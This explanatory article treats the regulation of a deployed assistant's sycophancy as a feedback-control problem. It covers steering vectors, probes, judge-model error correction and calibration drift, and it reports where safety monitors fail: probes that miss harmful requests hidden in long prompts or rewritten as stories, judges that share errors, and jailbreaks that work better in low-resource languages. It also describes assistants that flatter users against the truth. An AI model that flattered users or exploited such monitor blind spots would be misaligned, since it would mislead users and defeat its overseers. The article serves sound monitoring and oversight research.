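# Controlling deployed AI behaviour through proxy signals: measurement error, model mismatch and robustness

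## The control loop and its vocabulary

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to make a system behave as its operator wants. Its central idea is the feedback loop, in which a sensor measures what the system is doing, and a controller compares the measurement with a desired value and changes something in response. Thermostats and cruise control in cars work this way. Devices that use feedback to regulate the level of a liquid are more than 2,000 years old, according to *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005). Steam engines had speed governors in the eighteenth century, but most of the theory dates from the twentieth.

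An operator can put a deployed AI model inside such a loop. For example, the operator might want a chat assistant to flatter its users less, or to keep toxic language below some level. The operator cannot measure flattery directly, so they watch a stand-in, such as a classifier's score, another model's rating or user complaints, and adjust the assistant when the stand-in drifts. "Control" has its engineering sense here. AI safety researchers commonly use the word to mean keeping a model harmless even if it works against its overseers.

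### A running example

Sycophancy, as Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, define it, is agreeing with a user's stated opinion whether or not the opinion is correct. Let y be an assistant's true level of sycophancy, averaged over a batch of conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100. It starts at 50, and the operator wants to hold it at 20. The operator has one dial, with setting a, and each unit on the dial moves y by g points:

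y = d + g·a

Everything else that affects the assistant's sycophancy goes into d, so d is the level at which y sits when the dial is at zero. The operator never gets y itself. What comes back is a reading,

m = c·y + b + noise

in which c converts points of sycophancy into units of the reading, b is a constant offset, and the noise varies at random from one reading to the next with standard deviation σ.

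| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | y | The true quantity the operator wants to hold near a chosen level | Sycophancy: 50 at the start, 20 wanted |
| Proxy signal | m | The measured stand-in for y | A score computed from the assistant's conversations |
| Setpoint | r | The value at which the controller tries to hold m | 20, if c = 1 and b = 0 |
| Adjustment | a | What the controller can change | A dial, at 0 to begin with |
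| Response | g | Movement of y per unit of a | 10 points |
| Disturbance | d | Anything other than a that moves y | 50 at the start; higher if users begin to fish for praise |
| Controller gain | K | Change in a per unit of error, r − m | The operator's choice |
| Loop gain | k = gK | Movement of y per unit of error | Follows from g and K |

The setpoint r is on the proxy's scale because the controller receives only m. If the score ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, c would be 0.01 and the operator would have to enter a setpoint of 0.2. The operator therefore needs a belief about c and b to choose r.

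A control textbook from Pearson calls this kind of loop, which holds an output steady against disturbances that nobody knows in advance, a regulator. The dial can be almost anything that changes what the assistant does. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method of accident analysis to AI, lists updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), new safeguards on the interface through which others use the model, a second AI to manage the first, and emergency shutdown. Shutdown is a poor dial for regulation because it has only two positions. Much of the recent experimental work seeks finer adjustment by intervening inside the model.

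### Reading and steering a model from the inside

As a language model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the context so far. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the usual term, residual stream, for the representation that passes from one layer to the next. One can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions roughly correspond to recognisable properties of the output.

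A probe is a small classifier or linear readout trained on activations to predict one of those properties. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes linear probes for sycophantic behaviour at several places inside a model. A linear probe's learned weights define a direction, and a new activation's position along it gives a score that can serve as m. A cruder method, which needs no training, takes the difference between the average activations from sycophantic replies and those from replies that hold firm. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three such directions, built from replies in which a model did or did not give up its answer to an exam question. The direction that shifted capitulation most, and left the text most coherent, came from replies to which the researchers had added an explicit phrase, such as an apology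 or a refusal to back down. The wording of the examples therefore affects the quality of the direction, even when the behaviour is the same.

Activation steering uses a direction to write instead of read. While the model runs, the operator adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation h at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

The model's weights do not change. The remaining layers process the shifted activation, which changes the output. The strength α is a natural candidate for the adjustment a.

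Kelkar and colleagues provide a real counterpart to the running example. They gave two models 300 philosophical questions, each stating the user's opinion and offering two answers, and asked each question with the answers in both orders. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the user's side 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84% of the time. A vector built specifically for sycophancy, at a strength of −2000, lowered Gemma's rate by 8.9 percentage points; a ready-made vector for the role of "Skeptic", extracted without any data on sycophancy, lowered it by 9.6. If the purpose-built vector acted linearly, g would be about 0.0045 points per unit of strength, which shows how arbitrary a dial's units can be. These rates are not on the same scale as the running example, because choosing at random between two answers would match the user's side half the time. A rate of 50% on this benchmark therefore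 means no preference for the user's side, while 50 in the example means a good deal of flattery.

The same experiments show the limits of the equation y = d + g·a. Sycophancy did not rise or fall steadily over the full range of strengths, and at a strength of 500 one vector made Qwen repeat a single phrase. A constant g therefore describes the response fairly well over only part of the range. The benchmark also differs from the target behaviour. On one opinion prompt, the Skeptic vector changed a flattering reply into a disagreeing one, but the model's recorded choice between the two answers did not change.

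### Open loop and closed loop

In open-loop control, the operator works out the adjustment beforehand and does not change it. With d = 50 and g = 10, the right setting is a = −3, which gives y = 50 − 30 = 20. If the users change and d rises to 60, sycophancy rises to 30 and stays there, because the adjustment does not depend on a measurement. A mistake about the response g has a similar effect. If g is really 7, the same setting gives y = 29 from the first day.

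In closed-loop control the adjustment depends on the reading. A simple rule is to change a by K(r − m) after every batch of conversations. Take K = 0.05, so that k = 0.5, and assume for the moment that the readings are perfect (c = 1, b = 0, no noise). The first error is 20 − 50 = −30, the dial moves by −1.5, and y falls to 35. The next batches bring it to 27.5 and then 23.75, each round removing half of what is left. When d rises by 10 the rule takes out that error too, without anyone having to find out what the users are doing differently. If g is 7 instead of 10, y approaches 20 more slowly but still gets there. (This rule is the integral part of the proportional–integral–derivative family, the standard kit of industrial control.)

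Bechhoefer quantifies the benefit of feedback for another simple controller, which acts in proportion to the present error. In open loop, a 10% drift in the system's response produces a 10% drift in its output. Closing the loop divides the output drift by 1 + k, where k is the loop gain, so a gain of 9 reduces it to about 1%. However, FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion to a standard textbook on feedback, notes that a badly designed loop can make a stable system unstable, and that any loop carries sensor noise into the system. An open loop avoids both problems because it has no sensor.

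Feedback also outperformed fixed steering in a language model. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) reports experiments on a diffusion language model, which writes by repeatedly refining a whole passage. The steering was intended to tilt answers towards a chosen target over a comparator. Without steering, the gap between the two was 1.8. A controller that adjusted the steering strength in response to measurements widened the gap to 16.7, at an average strength of 3.28. Applying 3.28 as a constant produced a gap of only 3.5 and left 20.8% of outputs corrupt, against 7.8% under feedback, because one strength was too weak for some items and too strong for others. Another open-loop test held each item at the average strength the controller had used on that item, and the gap reached 8.4. More than half of the controller's gain therefore came from changing the strength while the model was writing, which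 no setting fixed in advance can reproduce. These conditions favoured feedback because the controller tracked the probability of the target answer, which is close to the outcome the experiment scored, whereas an operator worried about sycophancy seldom has a signal that close.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also cites several earlier studies in which applying one fixed steering strength across varied inputs gave disappointing results. In robotics, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats a constant steering coefficient as open-loop control and attributes failed tasks to it, since the robot's surroundings change while the coefficient does not. Its method instead computes an error at every time step, such as the difference between an object's current height and a target of twice its initial height, and uses that error to set the coefficients.

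A robot's camera can check a height. In the sycophancy loop the perfect readings were an assumption, and three things can be wrong once it goes:

- **Reading error.** The offset b or the scale c differs from what the operator believes, or noise swamps the reading. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* adds that feedback from an AI system may be missing altogether, or manipulated.
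- **Wrong response.** The true g differs from the one for which the operator designed the controller. Engineers call this model mismatch.
- **A proxy that comes apart from the target.** The adjustment moves m without moving y in step, so that the equation for m no longer holds.

### Alignment as a feedback problem

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people must steer intelligent machines by feedback. "Human action is a feedback action", he wrote, and he concluded that the power to stop a machine is not enough to avert a disaster if the people in charge lack the information they need to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia. Patients with this condition may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because they get no feedback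 about their body's position. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory set to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Modern training methods only partly fit the control-loop picture. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a control loop in which the language model is the system, human judgements are the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) instead treats training a network as the design of an open-loop control. The two descriptions cover different periods. Feedback shapes the weights during training, but in the second paper's analysis the finished weights are the control input,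 computed beforehand and then applied to whatever data the model receives. A model deployed with frozen weights and no monitoring is like the dial left at −3.

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argued that alignment research should adopt formal control theory, and sketched a toy model in which a controller holds a noisy safety score near a target while a filter estimates the language model's hidden state. Perrier rejected the objection that language models are too large and too nonlinear for this approach, because stochastic and robust control exist for systems that nobody can model exactly. These methods do work without an exact model, but each needs some description of the uncertainty, and the toy model simply assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian noise of known size.

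Beren Millidge gave a different argument for feedback control in February 2025. Millidge argued that current alignment methods suit models that stop learning before release, but that models that keep learning in use, and especially those that help design their successors, will drift unpredictably however well they start out. Millidge compared trying to get an AI's values exactly right at the outset to aiming a rocket at Mars and never correcting its course. Turbulence at launch would send the rocket millions of kilometres wide, and a physicist who knew nothing of feedback might correctly prove that no launch angle is precise enough. Real missions reach Mars because they measure and correct their course. A feedback loop can also work with a crude model of the system, as long as adjusting a control in one direction reliably moves the behaviour in a consistent direction. Millidge did not claim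 that the other requirements were already met: sensors for misalignment, a definition of the target, adjustments that cover the ways a model can drift, and delays short enough for corrections to arrive in time.

One critic replied that a controller is only as good as the feedback it receives, and that in alignment the target is vague and no reliable sensor measures the distance to it. If such a sensor existed, the critic argued, most of control theory would be unnecessary, because developers could train the weights directly until the reading was right. Because none exists, the loop fails through Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

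The objection that we lack an instrument for measuring alignment is hard to dispute, and Millidge had conceded much of it by calling for large advances in interpretability. The claim that a good instrument would make control theory unnecessary is weaker. Training a model once to the right reading doesn't correct for later disturbances, and a model that keeps learning creates disturbances of its own. The two sides disagree about how good the measurement has to be. The rocket in Millidge's example needs only rough, frequent measurements of its position. The objector worries that the errors in an alignment signal may not be as harmless, because correcting towards the signal can change what it measures. Others replied that rocket engineers know the laws of motion, while nobody has comparable laws for how a model's values change as it improves itself. Millidge had already listed finding at least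 the outline of such laws as work to be done.

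## Choosing the proxy signal and measuring its error

How accurate a proxy signal has to be depends on what the controller does with it. An operator who wants to hold an assistant's sycophancy at 20 has four main kinds of signal to choose from. The first is a projection of the model's activations onto a direction, or a probe's score. The second is a classifier, a separate model that scores text for one behaviour. A verifier is similar, but checks an output against something definite, such as a reference answer or a program's tests. The third is a judge model, a general-purpose language model that rates conversations according to written instructions. The fourth is user feedback, which includes ratings, complaints and surveys.

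| Signal | Access it needs | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection or probe | The model's activations | Close to nothing, since the model computes them anyway | Available during a reply | Offset and scale shift with language, length and format |
| Classifier or verifier | The text | One run of a small model or program | Moments after a reply | False alarms swamp true cases when the behaviour is rare; verifiers cover only what a test can check |
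| Judge model | The text and a rubric | Up to that of running the assistant itself | Seconds, or longer in batches | Misses subtle cases and shares mistakes with other judges |
| User feedback | Users' reactions | Little for ratings, much for careful surveys | Hours to weeks | Can have the wrong sign |

Monitoring every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that passed a conversation to Flash only when the probe's score was intermediate made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

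User feedback is a poor signal for sycophancy in particular. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that human preference signals reward fluent, confident and agreeable answers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating conversations, divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and its results suggest that not all of these put users off. Suppose the operator uses the complaint rate as m, expecting complaints to rise with flattery. If flattered users complain less, c is negative. The controller reduces sycophancy to lower complaints, complaints rise, and the controller reduces sycophancy further, so the loop moves away from its setpoint.

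### Why a good predictor can control badly

Researchers usually compare probes and classifiers by AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 40 to every score leaves it unchanged, but a controller that compares the score with a setpoint would then be off by 40 points.

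Villuri and colleagues found a large error of this kind in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered yes every time, although half the conclusions did not follow. The gap between its output scores for "yes" and "no" still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, but all the gaps lay on the "yes" side of the threshold, with an offset of 4.6 standard deviations. Shifting the threshold by a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on types of argument not used in the fit. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because it moved the offset to nearly zero. An operator who uses such scores as m should therefore expect prompt edits to change b, possibly by a lot.

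Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, a set of tests for signals that guide interventions, works out where a signal has to be right. Let h be the model's activations, z(h) the true quantity and ẑ(h) the estimate from an observer, the procedure that turns measurements into the number on which the controller acts. Suppose both are linear with an offset:

z(h) = b_T + β_T·h

ẑ(h) = b_E + β_E·h

From a starting state h₀, the controller can reach only states that differ from h₀ by a combination of the allowed edit directions. The observer's estimate ẑ equals the true value z at all of these states if and only if ẑ(h₀) = z(h₀) and the difference in weights, β_T − β_E, has no component along any allowed direction. This is because an edit v changes the gap between truth and estimate by (β_T − β_E)·v, so the gap is zero for every allowed v exactly when both conditions hold.

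Erramilli's example is an activation with three coordinates, of which the controller can move only the first two. A wrong weight on the third coordinate cannot cause a control error, since no adjustment changes that coordinate. But if the observer's weight on the first coordinate is 2 and the true weight is 1, an adjustment that moves the behaviour by 10 points moves the reading by 20, and the controller stops halfway to the target.

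This is a weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, but it is harder to meet in a deployed model. Each new prompt gives a new starting state, so the third coordinate may differ between conversations even though the controller never changes it. A wrong weight on that coordinate then acts as an offset that varies between conversations. Ordinary validation is also a poor test of the second condition. A probe trained on unsteered conversations might rank them well by detecting something that tends to accompany flattery, such as a user stating an opinion. Steering the assistant doesn't change what the user wrote, so the probe's reading would change less than the assistant's behaviour.

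A signal that detects a behaviour accurately can still lead to bad decisions if it leaves out something the operator cares about. One ObserverBench task concerns requests to a workspace assistant, such as reading or deleting a file. Each request comes in two versions, one with permission and one without. The controller blocks the 10% of requests with the highest scores, escalates the next 10% and allows the rest. Unauthorised deletions incur a higher loss than unauthorised reads. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its average loss was 3.334, slightly worse than the 3.176 for a score based only on the requested operation. Half of the requests were violations, far more than the controller could block or escalate, and the probe's score did not prioritise deletions over reads. Multiplying that score by the severity of the operation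 reduced the AUROC to 0.954 but also reduced the loss to 2.155.

The same thing could happen with sycophancy. An average flattery score may give praise for a haircut the same weight as agreement with a dangerous plan to stop taking medicine. The controller can then reach its setpoint by removing only the harmless kind.

Averages can also mislead by hiding variation between prompts. Erramilli also tested which attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) to disable in GPT-2 so that the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence would fall by exactly one unit. One observer predicted the average fall for each set of heads. Another, with the same measurements and features, predicted the loss, which is the average distance from the target over individual prompts. A set of heads that lowers the preference by one unit on every prompt has no loss, while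 a set that alternates between zero and two has the same average and a loss of one. Training on the loss reduced it by 18.5%, from 1.093 to 0.891. Disabling no heads would have given a loss of 1.000, so the observer that predicted averages did worse than no intervention. On a different task with Qwen2.5-7B, training on the loss gave an improvement of 8.9%. With a target of half a unit in GPT-2, however, doing nothing beat both observers.

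In the running example, a batch average of 20 could come from an assistant that is mildly flattering to everyone, or from one that is blunt with half its users and fawning with the other half. An operator who cares about the difference needs a signal that also includes the spread of scores.

Erramilli recommends checking whether the model's output already contains the information in an internal signal, and whether a classifier trained on the input text does as well, before relying on that signal. In the permissions task, the output did contain it: the model's own scores for "block" and "allow", weighted by severity, gave a loss of 1.744, against 1.740 for perfect knowledge of the permissions. Villuri and colleagues similarly found that an 8-billion-parameter model's output scores ranked valid conclusions with an AUC of 0.980, and that a probe added only 0.008. Two further checks are whether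 the signal persists when the model isn't asked for a verdict, and how it performs at the audit budget and violation rate expected in use. The budget and violation rate can change how signals rank. In a test on Gemma 2 9B, where 1% of submitted programs contained a backdoor and the controller could audit 2%, a prompted monitor had a higher AUROC than one of the probes (0.893 against 0.870) but let through more backdoors on average (10.8 against 9.1 out of about 15). The difference varied enough between samples that the probe was not reliably better.

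### Choosing what to hold constant

Chemical engineers have a related problem, because recomputing the settings that minimize a plant's running cost after every disturbance would take a detailed model and perfect measurements. Skogestad (2000), in *Plantwide control*, proposed looking for variables that the plant can hold at constant setpoints with an acceptable loss, where the loss is the difference between the actual cost and the lowest possible cost under the same disturbance. He called this self-optimizing control. A cook baking a cake does this by holding the oven temperature constant instead of the heat input. Skogestad's later paper *Self-optimizing control* adds the example of a marathon runner, who does better to hold a constant heart rate than a constant speed because the runner should slow down on hills.

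Two errors cause the loss. A disturbance can move the signal's ideal value away from the setpoint, and measurement error or poor control can leave its true value away from the setpoint. A good signal keeps both errors small and responds strongly to the adjustment, so an error in the signal corresponds to only a small error in the adjustment. If there are several signals, they should not be closely correlated.

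These requirements can conflict. In Skogestad's smallest example, the cost is (a − d)², where a is the adjustment and d is a disturbance between −1 and 1, so the best adjustment always equals the disturbance. The controller can hold any one of three signals at zero, with an error of up to 1.

| Signal | How far d can move its ideal value | Movement per unit of a | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
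| m₁ = 0.1(a − d) | 0 | 0.1 | 100 |
| m₂ = 20a | 20 | 20 | 1.10 |
| m₃ = 10a − 5d | 5 | 10 | 0.36 |

m₁ is by far the worst signal to control, even though it is zero exactly when the adjustment is best. It moves so little that a reading error of 1 puts the adjustment off by 10, for a loss of 10². m₂ measures only the dial, so holding it constant is open-loop control, but the loss is still about 90 times smaller than with m₁. m₃, a compromise between the two, gives the smallest loss. m₁ would be best if there were no measurement error, and m₂ would be best if there were no disturbances.

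Skogestad's quick way of comparing signals is to divide how far each one moves per unit of adjustment by the sum of its two errors, and choose the signal with the largest result. Suppose a probe's score moves by 8 for each unit on the sycophancy dial. The reading that corresponds to y = 20 varies by up to 12 across users' languages, and the measurement error is at most 2. A judge's score moves by 5 per unit, with a variation of 3 and a measurement error of 3. The result is 8/14 = 0.57 for the probe and 5/6 = 0.83 for the judge. Each unit on the dial changes sycophancy by 10 points, so holding the probe's score constant could leave the assistant 17.5 points off target, compared with 12 for the judge's score, even though the probe is more sensitive and has a smaller measurement error.

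Intuition about which signal is best can be badly wrong. Skogestad compared eight candidates for controlling a simple chemical reactor. Residence time, the ratio of the reactor's contents to the flow, was the best, but replacing one component of the feed with another almost reversed the ranking. He therefore recommends computing the loss for each candidate over the expected disturbances and errors. No one has a model of an AI assistant comparable to a chemical engineer's model of a reactor, so an operator would have to estimate these losses from trials.

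### Measuring offset, scale and noise

Those trials need trusted labels, which are ratings of y by people or by a slower procedure that the operator has good reason to believe. The operator collects batches of conversations at several levels of sycophancy, gets them labelled, and fits a straight line to the pairs of y and m. The slope estimates c, the intercept estimates b, and the scatter around the line estimates σ.

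Suppose batches with true levels of 10, 30 and 50 have average scores of 17, 33 and 49. Then the slope c is 0.8 and the offset b is 9, so the right setpoint for y = 20 is 0.8 × 20 + 9 = 25. Using 20 as the setpoint would hold the assistant's true level at (20 − 9)/0.8 = 13.75. If σ is 4 for one batch, a single reading leaves y uncertain by 4/0.8 = 5 points. Averaging four batches would halve that uncertainty but slow the response, and it would not correct an error in b.

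ObserverBench's condition affects which conversations to label. Some must come from the model at other dial settings, because controlling the model requires knowing how the score follows changes in the dial. Batches that differ because their users differ show only how the score follows variation between users.

Scoring the same conversations repeatedly measures a judge's random noise but not its offset. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes this distinction by comparing two locally run judge models with nine human raters on 300 responses. The human ratings correlated at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among the raters probably explains little of the gap between humans and judges.

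The residuals from the fitted line should look random when plotted against y, the dial setting, the topic and the language. If they don't, the error is state-dependent, and a single pair of values for b and c isn't enough. For example, a judge that detects gushing praise but not quiet agreement may become less sensitive as the controller removes the obvious cases.

### Correcting a flag rate

Often the signal is the share of conversations that a classifier or judge flags. Two numbers then describe the error. Sensitivity, s, is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity, q, is the share of clean cases that it passes. If the true rate is θ, the expected flag rate is

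p = sθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ) = (s + q − 1)θ + (1 − q)

which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the classical misclassification relationship. It has the form m = c·y + b, with c = s + q − 1 and b = 1 − q.

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 2% of conversations are sycophantic, it flags 0.90 × 2% = 1.8% of conversations correctly and 0.05 × 98% = 4.9% by mistake. The raw flag rate is therefore 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms. Even with no sycophancy, the rate would be 5%, so an operator who sets a target of 2% for the raw flag rate cannot reach it. The controller from the running example would find the rate above target after every batch and keep increasing the steering, even after sycophancy had disappeared, until it damaged the text.

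Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + q − 1)/(s + q − 1)

The corrected rate here is (p − 0.05)/0.85, where p is the raw reading, so a reading of 6.7% gives 2% and a reading of 5% gives zero. The operator can correct every reading or move the setpoint from 2% to 6.7%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With these error rates, the raw reading is too high when fewer than a third of conversations are sycophantic and too low when more are.

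*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers. A GPT-5.4 classifier decided whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, which gives θ = (p − 0.032)/0.840. The researchers set the estimate to zero whenever p fell below 0.032. This false-alarm rate is based on only three mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The study therefore included the uncertainty about the classifier in its confidence intervals.

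In a loop, random sampling noise averages out over later batches, but an error in the estimated sensitivity or specificity is the same in every batch. If each batch in the example has 1,000 conversations, sampling leaves the corrected rate uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points (one standard deviation). Estimating the specificity from 200 clean conversations adds about 1.8 points of uncertainty, and reducing that to a quarter of a point would take about 10,000 labelled clean conversations. Errors in the estimated sensitivity matter much less at such a low rate because they affect only the few true cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals for the corrected rate and a method for dividing the labelling effort.

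The correction divides by s + q − 1, so a weak judge magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when this divisor is small, and that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate on all of them. That assumption is demanding for a control loop, because each dial setting in effect produces a slightly different model. In an extreme case, *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. For one batch it reported no failures. No correction can recover the true rate from a reading of zero, and a controller acting on that reading would have made no change to the agents.

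Trusted labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if people mislabel some conversations, the measured sensitivity is the judge's agreement with those people. The operator can correct for this if the human error rates are known and the judge's errors are independent of the human ones. Independence is doubtful for sycophancy, because a polite tone might fool both the judge and the people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an LLM's ratings agreed with people's at least as well as people's agreed with each other. A calculation in the paper shows how this can happen. If the LLM is right 93% of the time and each person 84%, with independent errors, the LLM agrees with a person about 79% of the time, and two people agree about 73% of the time.

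People also find it easier to say whether a reply is sycophantic than how sycophantic it is. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, reports that five raters reached a kappa of 0.58 on the yes-or-no question but only 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.) The raters were not independent of the author and there were only 73 responses, but the gap is still a reason to define y as the share of conversations that are sycophantic instead of an average severity. Labels may not be reliable enough to support a 0-to-100 scale like the one in the running example.

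### How large judge-model errors are

Published error rates for sycophancy judges vary considerably. A GPT-4-based judge in *SyPS* (2026) matched human labels 86.4% of the time (kappa 0.73) after the researchers excluded unclear cases. The judge in *The Granularity Gap* raised no false alarms but missed 3 of the 9 sycophantic responses.

*PersistBench* (2026) compared its sycophancy judge with 50 human labels. The judge gave the same score as the human 54% of the time and came within one point 84% of the time. As a yes-or-no test, it had a precision of 83% (the share of its flags that were right) and a sensitivity of 81%. These figures imply 25 correct flags, 5 false alarms, 6 misses and 14 correct passes. The specificity is then 14/19, or 74%, so the judge would still flag about 26% of conversations if the model stopped flattering anyone. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only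 19 clean conversations. Precision is the wrong figure to rely on, since it depends on how common sycophancy was in the test set.

Some of the error comes from how the behaviour is defined. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIGS* that many benchmarks count empathy as sycophancy. Suppose a user who believes that the earth is flat says that friends have humiliated them for it. A good reply would sympathise with the user about the humiliation but still say that the earth is round. A metric that counts any acknowledgement of feelings as sycophancy would rate that reply below a cold lecture. The FIGS benchmark therefore uses a judge model to read each whole conversation and score sycophancy and appropriate support separately, each from 1 (a pass) to 4 (a failure that is central to the reply or persists across turns). For a controller, confusing empathy with sycophancy is worse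 than a random error of the same size, because making the model less warm would lower the measured sycophancy just as making it less flattering would.

Other judges lean consistently in one direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, three of the judge models missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, whatever the prompt. For one of them, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by 14 to 1 with one prompt and 20 to 1 with another, but by only about 5 to 1 when the prompt included examples. Adding examples shifted the judges' thresholds rather than making them uniformly better. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from assessing many of the worst cases, where its readings mattered most. A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which graded sycophancy in relationship advice, GPT-5 Mini agreed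 better with human scores on its own answers than on those of Gemini 3 Flash, while Gemini as a judge was more accurate on GPT-5 Mini's answers than on its own.

Asking several judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers and measured how strongly their errors correlated. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

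n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, with ρ = 0.56, so they counted as about 1.4 judges. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, their accuracy fell to 71% and ρ was 0.60. Taking a majority vote there gave 68%, slightly worse than the average judge alone. Ten weaker open-weight judges counted as about 3.5.

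Cheap and expensive judges can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that a cheaper, specialised model had made on HealthBench, a test of answers about health. Three language-model judges repeated the wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. In the running example, a panel averages out the errors that differ between judges, but shared errors stay in b, and the judges' agreement makes them harder to notice.

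### How the error changes with conditions

A calibration is valid for the conditions in which the operator made it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied a direction in Qwen3-32B that separates the model's default assistant state from states in which it plays another character. Earlier work had used English text to set a threshold along this direction, and a controller intervenes whenever the activations fall below it. Yoo and colleagues measured the model's average default state in 31 languages and found that only the English one lay above the threshold. In the other 30, the controller would intervene on the assistant's default behaviour, and the correction would be largest in languages with little text on the web.

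The direction also differs. Its cosine similarity with the English direction (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, whereas two separate English extractions had a similarity of 0.969. If the Swahili direction is the right one for Swahili, moving one unit along it changes the English probe's reading by only 0.378 units. Both b and c have therefore changed. Noise doesn't seem to explain the low Swahili figure, because two Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886 with each other. However, a language model translated all the prompts, and no human checked the translations.

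Part of the shift may be real. Yoo and colleagues suggest that in languages with less text the default assistant is closer to role-playing, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks work better in those languages. If so, the lower reading partly reflects a difference in y, and recalibrating until every language reads the same would hide a weakness that the operator ought to correct. The operator cannot separate the two explanations from activations alone and needs trusted labels in each language.

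A probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, mainly computer code with a harmful request somewhere inside. A linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, because a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better, missing 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. The probe the team selected uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 8.58% of short attacks and 3.03% of long ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

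Using the highest score anywhere in a prompt creates the opposite risk, because a long prompt offers many chances for a false alarm. One variant flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.23%. The selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns and 42.46% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories. Language-model classifiers can also do worse on long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's miss rate rose from 11.37% to 55.41%.

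Different groups of requests can need different thresholds even when the signal ranks perfectly within each group. Erramilli's permissions task had four groups of equal size, some with an operation or a prompt format that was absent from the probe's training data. The AUROC was 1.000 in every group, but score levels differed between groups. With a single cutoff, 63.2% of the interventions went to one group and 18.4% to the group where both the operation and the format were new. Setting a cutoff for each group might fix this, but the calibration data contained no examples of the new operation or the new format.

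## Measuring how the model responds to an adjustment

A calibrated signal measures the assistant's current level of sycophancy. To choose a correction, the operator also needs to know g, the assistant's response to an adjustment. Overestimating g only slows the loop, but underestimating it badly may make the loop unstable.

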